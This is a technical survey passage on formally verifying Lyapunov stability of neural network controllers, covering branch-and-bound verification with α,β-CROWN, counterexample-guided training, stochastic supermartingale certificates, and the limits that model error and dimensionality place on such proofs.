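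All the simulated runs from the first set entered the certified region and were inside it at every later recorded time. Because the simulator only approximates the motion, this does not prove that the exact trajectories enter the region. Osinenko therefore claims no guarantee for the full swing-up, and says the main theoretical gap is the lack of a proof of feasibility or of entry into the region from distant starts.

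## Decrease verified at every state of a region

Osinenko's 600 successful runs show what happens only from the starting states tested. Before the controller runs, a verifier can cover a whole region by proving that the decrease condition holds at every state in it. This proof requires a mathematical model of the closed loop, which LAC and POLYC do not need.

The earlier loop, which halves s when |s| is below 0.9 and otherwise multiplies it by 1.2, satisfies LAC's averaged constraint with L = s² and a buffer of evenly spread states. A verifier would return any state with |s| of at least 0.9 as a counterexample. It could still certify the smaller region where |s| is below 0.9, from which every trajectory converges.

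### Training against counterexamples

In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao alternated training with verification. A learner adjusts the controller and L to reduce the Lyapunov risk at a finite set of states. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a formula, then searches the region for a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions. The learner adds any such state to its training set and continues. Training ends with a certificate when the solver proves that no violating state exists in the region.

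Yang and colleagues write that the 2019 method struggled beyond two dimensions, and they mention errors and problems with reproducing it. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out that the controller need not output the action that holds the system at the target. The target may therefore not be an equilibrium, so the convergence guarantee is unsound.

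Yang and colleagues avoid this by building the property into the controller. If φ is the controller network and u* is the action that holds the system at the target, the controller applies φ(s) − φ(0) + u*, clipped to the permitted range. At s = 0 this is exactly u*. They treat L in the same way. One of their two forms is

L(s) = |ψ(s) − ψ(0)| + ‖As‖₁,

where ψ is a network, A is an invertible matrix and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The other form is quadratic. Both are zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever the weights, which leaves only the decrease to verify.

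Projected gradient descent can replace the solver during training and takes less computation. It starts from random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that most increases the violation of the decrease condition, keeping it inside the region of interest. A graphics processor can do this for many states at once. The search can miss violations, so the verifier still has to run after training.

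Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, note that training only to remove violations could make L so large that almost no state lies below the certified threshold. The certified region would then be tiny. Yang and colleagues counter this with a loss term that pushes L below the threshold at chosen states, which expands the region to include them.

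### The statement to prove

Let B be a box of states around the target, ρ a threshold for L, and κ a number between zero and one. Yang and colleagues verify that every state s in B satisfies at least one of these:

- L(s) ≥ ρ,
- L(f(s)) ≤ (1 − κ)L(s), and f(s) is in B.

The certified region consists of the states in B with L below ρ. From any of these states, the next state is in B and has a lower L, so it is also in the certified region. After t steps, L is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its initial value, so L tends to zero and the state converges to the target. With κ = 0.1, L falls below 1 per cent of its initial value within 44 steps.

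Earlier methods, including those of Chang, Roohi and Gao and of Wu and colleagues, required L to decrease throughout the box B but certified only the largest sublevel set that fits inside it. This requirement is too strict near the edges of the box, where the controller may be unable to stabilise the system, and it also yields a smaller certified region.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the second point with the loop s′ = 0.9s in the plane, the square from −1 to 1 on each axis, and L equal to the squared distance from the centre. The older condition certifies the disc of radius 1, with an area of 3.14. The new condition certifies the whole square, with an area of 4, because every step from the square leads back into it. The change mattered more for a planar quadrotor, which has a six-dimensional state. When they trained a controller for it with the older condition, the search always found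 counterexamples. With the new condition, training reached a controller that the verifier could certify.

### How bounds over boxes become a proof

The controller, the model and L consist of simple operations, so a program can bound their output over a whole box of inputs. For example, in the loop s′ = s³ with L = s², L drops by s² − s⁶ at each step. If s lies between positive numbers a and b, then s² is at least a² and s⁶ is at most b⁶, so the drop is at least a² − b⁶. If this bound is positive, L decreases throughout the interval. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the program splits the interval in half and checks each half.

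| Interval | Lower bound on the drop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.521 | Split |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.006 | Split |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | −0.281 | Split |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.009 | Proved |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.074 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.132 | Proved |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | −0.041 | Split |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.228 | Proved |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.109 | Proved |

Five intervals cover the range from 0.1 to 0.9, and by symmetry the same proof works for negative states. This procedure, called branch and bound, uses many boxes where the bounds are loose and few elsewhere.

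α,β-CROWN uses tighter bounds than these. It encloses each nonlinear operation between two linear functions and carries the linear bounds through the whole calculation, which keeps track of how intermediate results depend on the same input. For each box, it tries to show either that L is at least ρ throughout or that the decrease and the return to B hold throughout. To find the largest certified region, Yang and colleagues repeat the verification with different values of ρ, halving the range of possible values each time.

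Checking a finite grid of states can also prove that L decreases at every state, if the change in L has a known Lipschitz constant K. When every state lies within a distance r of some grid point, a drop of more than Kr at every grid point proves a drop everywhere. In the example, K is 1.74 between 0.1 and 0.9. With a spacing of 0.01, r is 0.005 and Kr is 0.0087, while the smallest drop at a grid point is 0.01, so 81 points suffice. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) combines a grid check with a Gaussian process model learned from data. The model provides an error band around each prediction, and the resulting guarantee holds with high probability.

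### Leaving out the states nearest the target

Close to the target, the drop in L shrinks to zero, so a bound with any slack can no longer prove that the drop is positive. Extending the grid proof from 0.1 down to 0.01 requires a spacing of 0.0001, which takes 8,901 points instead of 81. The interval method fails here too, because its bound on an interval from 0 to b is −b⁶. This is negative however small b is, so splitting never finishes. For this loop, algebra can prove the decrease, since s² − s⁶ = s²(1 − s⁴) is positive whenever |s| is between 0 and 1, but such a proof is rarely possible with a neural network.

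According to Li and colleagues, Yang and colleagues exclude a small rectangle around the target from the verification. The proof shows that the state reaches this rectangle. Because the target is an equilibrium and the loop is continuous, a step from a small enough rectangle ends near the target, so the state stays close to it afterwards. Proving convergence to the target itself requires a separate argument, such as one based on a linear approximation with an error bound.

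Li and colleagues exclude a sublevel set instead. Their L is a network whose output passes through a function with values between 0 and 1, so nothing forces its minimum to lie exactly at the target, and small violations there are unavoidable. For a continuous-time system, they choose two levels c₁ < c₂ and verify that

- L falls at every state in the box with L between c₁ and c₂,
- at the edges of the box, the motion points inwards wherever L is at most c₂.

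A continuous trajectory cannot reach a higher level of L without crossing the band where L decreases. Trajectories that start with L at most c₂ therefore reach the inner set, where L is at most c₁, in finite time and stay there. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the verifier, also formulates the decrease check between two level sets for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system.

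This formulation can also save time. When Li and colleagues' program finds a counterexample near one of the levels, it moves that level to exclude the counterexample. Boxes it has already verified remain valid, so the program does not have to start again for each pair of levels.

An error in the exclusion can invalidate a certificate. For a planar aircraft with six state variables, Wu and colleagues meant to exclude only states where every variable was within 0.1 of its target value. Yang and colleagues found that the code excluded every state where at least one variable was that close, including every state in which the aircraft is level. In a box from −1 to 1 on each axis, the intended exclusion covers a millionth of the volume, while the coded one covers 47 per cent. Wu and colleagues corrected the code, but Yang and colleagues could not train a controller for this system with the corrected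 version.

### Systems, regions and run times

Yang and colleagues verified controllers that receive the full state and others that receive only sensor readings. For the second kind, another network, called an observer, estimates the state. The verifier must then cover every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of variables.

The table gives the time for verification alone. Li and colleagues work in continuous time, and the other two groups in discrete time.

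| Study | System | Variables | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Pendulum, full state | 2 | 33 s |
| Yang and colleagues | Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s |
| Yang and colleagues | Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor, full state | 6 | 1.1 h |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 8.9 h |
| Shi and colleagues | Planar quadrotor, full state | 6 | 49 s |
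| Shi and colleagues | Planar quadrotor, lidar | 8 | 0.8 h |
| Li and colleagues | Pendulum, full state | 2 | 4 s |
| Li and colleagues | Cart and pole | 4 | 21 h |
| Li and colleagues | Planar quadrotor, invariance only | 6 | 58 h |

Both of Yang and colleagues' quadrotor controllers are small networks, with two layers of eight units, and both use a quadratic L. The full-state box allows positions up to 0.75 metres from the target, tilts up to 90 degrees and speeds up to 4 metres per second. The lidar version only has to hold a constant height, and its box extends 0.1 metres above and below that height. The pendulum with an angle sensor has a motor limited to a third of the largest torque from gravity, but its box ends 72 degrees from upright, so it excludes the hanging position where a swing-up would start.

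Shi and colleagues obtained their shorter times by training on the verifier's bounds over boxes, because removing individual counterexamples lowers the violation at points without tightening those bounds. Their program divides B into smaller boxes, computes a guaranteed upper bound on the violation in each, and adjusts the networks to lower these bounds. After each pass through the data, it splits the boxes it cannot yet verify, choosing the axis that lowers the loss most. Some boxes can remain unverified when training ends, so α,β-CROWN makes the final check, starting from the boxes produced in training. The certified region for the quadrotor was 16 times as large as that of Yang and colleagues with the full state, and 164 times as large with lidar.

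For two-variable systems, Li and colleagues certified even larger regions. On a pendulum with a strong motor, their certified region had a mean area of 2,947, compared with 488 for Shi and colleagues' method and 71 for Yang and colleagues' method. In their tests on six two-variable problems, α,β-CROWN took about 4 seconds per problem, while dReal, an SMT solver common in earlier work, took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. On the cart and pole, dReal returned no answer.

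They take longer in higher dimensions partly because the continuous-time condition multiplies the gradient of L by the system's velocity, and linear functions bound products poorly. In discrete time the verifier only has to compare two values of L, but the proof does not cover what a physical system does between steps.

For the six-variable quadrotor, Li and colleagues verified the decrease only in a thin band, with L between 0.2 and 0.20001. This proves that trajectories cannot leave the set where L is at most 0.2, but a trajectory inside that set might circle forever without approaching the target. They also report a much larger estimated region of attraction, with 150,000 times the volume that the method of Shi and colleagues gave in their comparison, but they support it only with a search that found no counterexamples.

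*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) verifies a different property, contraction, for a quadrotor model with ten state variables. Contraction means that neighbouring trajectories approach each other under a learned measure of distance that depends on the state. The method bounds a matrix over a whole box and checks the 2ⁿ corners of the bounds, which is 1,024 corners for the quadrotor. Training produced the controller, the distance measure and a verified region in less than ten minutes after compilation. Under a symmetry assumption about the system, contraction is then used to derive a controller that can follow any trajectory the system is able to fly.

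### A critic trained on samples, then put through a verifier

Li and colleagues also ran what seems to be the closest available test of how a sample-trained critic fares under verification. Their training has two stages, and the first closely resembles actor-critic learning. It trains L towards

W(s) = tanh(a × the total future cost from s),

where a is a positive constant and the cost is a power of the distance from the target. The tanh function compresses the total into the range from 0 to 1, so W approaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, where the total becomes infinite. A function with this property is called a Zubov function. To avoid simulating each trajectory until it converges, the program simulates a short piece and uses L at the end of it for the rest, as a Bellman update does. There is no discounting. Unlike LAC, the method knows the equations of motion and uses them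 in the simulations and in the loss.

The second stage searches for counterexamples by gradient descent and trains L and the controller to remove them. Li and colleagues evaluated the results of each stage separately on the cart and pole, using three tests of increasing strength.

| Training | Sampled trajectories converge | Search finds no counterexample | Verifier proves the decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
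| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Second stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After the first stage, every sampled trajectory converged, but L violated the decrease condition in every case. An exact W decreases at every state in the region of attraction except the target, so the violations must come from errors in approximating W. The first two tests gave the same results on the planar quadrotor. A critic can therefore fail as a Lyapunov function even when the controller works and the training target is right.

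As in Chang and Gao's pendulum maps, violations by L do not show that the controllers were unstable. The first stage was still needed, because training on counterexamples alone produced nothing usable. Without a good starting point, new counterexamples accumulated faster than training removed them. The combination succeeded because sampling supplied a nearly correct pair of networks and the counterexamples corrected the remaining errors.

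The choice of samples also mattered. When Li and colleagues kept both stages but drew the first stage's states at random, all three success rates fell to zero. The final region of attraction filled less than 1 per cent of the training box, so random states rarely landed inside it. Their method instead uses gradients to select one batch of states inside the current estimate of the region and another where L is close to 1.

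### Expected decrease under noise

Han and colleagues designed LAC for stochastic systems, so the closest verified counterpart is the work of Lechner and colleagues on neural supermartingales. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. In symbols, Lechner and colleagues require a network L ≥ 0 to satisfy

E[L(s′) | s] ≤ L(s) − ε

at every state s outside a target set, for some fixed ε > 0. Since L cannot fall below zero, the expected number of steps before the state reaches the target set is at most L(s₀)/ε, which is why it arrives with probability one.

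Suppose a loop follows s′ = 0.5s + w, with w uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the critic is L = |s|. The interval from −2 to 2 can serve as the target set because no step from inside leaves it. Outside the interval, 0.5|s| is larger than any possible |w|, so the expected next value of L is 0.5|s|, a decrease of more than 1. A run that starts at 8 therefore needs at most 8 steps on average to reach the interval.

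For a neural network, the expectation has no such simple formula. Lechner and colleagues bound it by dividing the range of the noise into cells, taking the highest value that L can reach in each cell, and weighting these values by the cells' probabilities. Two cells are enough in the example. For a positive s, the next |s| is at most 0.5|s| if w is negative and at most 0.5|s| + 1 if w is positive. Each case has probability one half, so the expected next value is at most 0.5|s| + 0.5. This proves an expected fall of at least 0.5 outside the interval. A Lipschitz bound then extends the result from a grid of states to every state in the region.

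This well-behaved loop fails the averaged condition of LAC's theorem because its noise is persistent, while a diverging loop that fails a pointwise check can pass LAC's buffer estimate. However, checking the pointwise condition requires the equations of motion and the distribution of the noise. Lechner and colleagues tested their method only on systems with two state variables, including an inverted pendulum.

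The requirement that the system cannot leave the target set excludes many systems, including any loop with Gaussian noise and a bounded target. Ansaripour and colleagues removed this requirement in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2023). Their method trains a controller together with a modified supermartingale, which certifies that the system eventually settles within the target region with probability one, even if it can leave at first. Their tests also used two-variable systems.

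### Certifying an estimated decrease

All these proofs start from a model. A theorem in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* starts instead from an estimate of the decrease. The theorem concerns the distribution of states over many runs, described by a few parameters such as a mean and a standard deviation, and the policy acts on those parameters. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to a critic like LAC's, which evaluates individual states, but the central argument is the same.

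Let D(s) be the true change in L, and D̂(s) an estimate of it. Suppose that D̂(s) ≤ −σ(r) throughout a closed and bounded region, where r is the distance from the target and σ is a function that increases from zero. If the estimate is nowhere wrong by more than Δ, then

D(s) ≤ −σ(r) + Δ,

and L is certain to fall wherever σ(r) exceeds Δ. In the paper's worked example σ(r) = 0.25r², so the decrease is certain at distances greater than 2√Δ. An error of 0.01 leaves a radius of 0.2 uncertified, and halving that radius requires an error only a quarter as large. The theorem adds a second error term, because the policy has to act on estimated parameters, and it assumes that no step leads out of the region.

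The guarantee then depends on Δ, the largest error anywhere in the region. Bounding Δ requires either a model, or data throughout the region together with a limit on how quickly the error can change between states. A replay buffer provides neither that coverage nor that limit. A small average error on test data is not enough, because the estimate could be badly wrong between the data points.

This takes a lot of information even in the worked example, where the system has a single state variable with Gaussian noise and two parameters describe its distribution exactly. The procedure uses the true dynamics to calculate the error at about 12,000 points and takes the largest value. To allow for chance in the training data, it repeats the learning 49 times and uses the largest error from all the runs, which gives 99.4 per cent confidence that a further run has at least a 90 per cent probability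 of staying within the bound. To keep the error in the policy's input small indefinitely, the number of fresh samples has to grow at every step.

The resulting certificate covers only the decrease outside a set around the target, and that set is much larger than the one in which the learned loop actually settles. The paper gives no certificate for its HalfCheetah experiments and lists bounding the errors from data alone as a next step. The theorem therefore shows what a data-based certificate would need, but not yet how to obtain one for an unknown system.

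### Model errors and the number of dimensions

A proof about a model applies to the real system only if the model is accurate enough. Suppose the real next state is always within e of the predicted one, and L changes by at most K_L per unit of distance. If the verifier has shown that L at the predicted next state is at most (1 − κ)L(s), then L at the real next state is at most (1 − κ)L(s) + K_L e. So L still falls as long as L(s) is greater than K_L e/κ. For the model s′ = 0.5s with L = |s|, κ is 0.5 and K_L is 1. With a prediction error of up to 0.01, the state still converges to the interval from −0.02 to 0.02, but not necessarily to zero. The predicted state must also be at least e inside the edges of the box, so that the real state does not leave it.

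None of this helps unless e is known for the whole region. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small neural network, which approximates them using only operations that most verifiers can handle. Solvers have to prove properties of L in random rings between two level sets. These proofs apply to the fitted network, and extending them to the original equations would require a bound on the fitting error.

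The certified region may also be smaller than the full set of states from which the controller converges. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the pendulum and the lidar quadrotor converged from many states outside their certified regions. A controller that fails verification may therefore still work well, and verification may have failed because of L, loose bounds or too little computing time.

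The number of state variables remains the hardest limit. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with it, as with the grid proposed for POLYC. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) reports that exactly verified neural Lyapunov functions reach six to twelve state variables. The work it counts includes a method by Dai and colleagues (2021). Yang and colleagues note that this method's solver needs a piecewise linear approximation of the dynamics. Long and colleagues, who enlarged certified regions with a multi-step condition, still describe verifying ordinary reinforcement learning policies as computationally challenging.

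Li and colleagues reached this limit with a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables. They sampled more than a million trajectories from the estimated region of attraction, and all converged. But even after prolonged training on counterexamples, longer searches often found new states where L did not fall.
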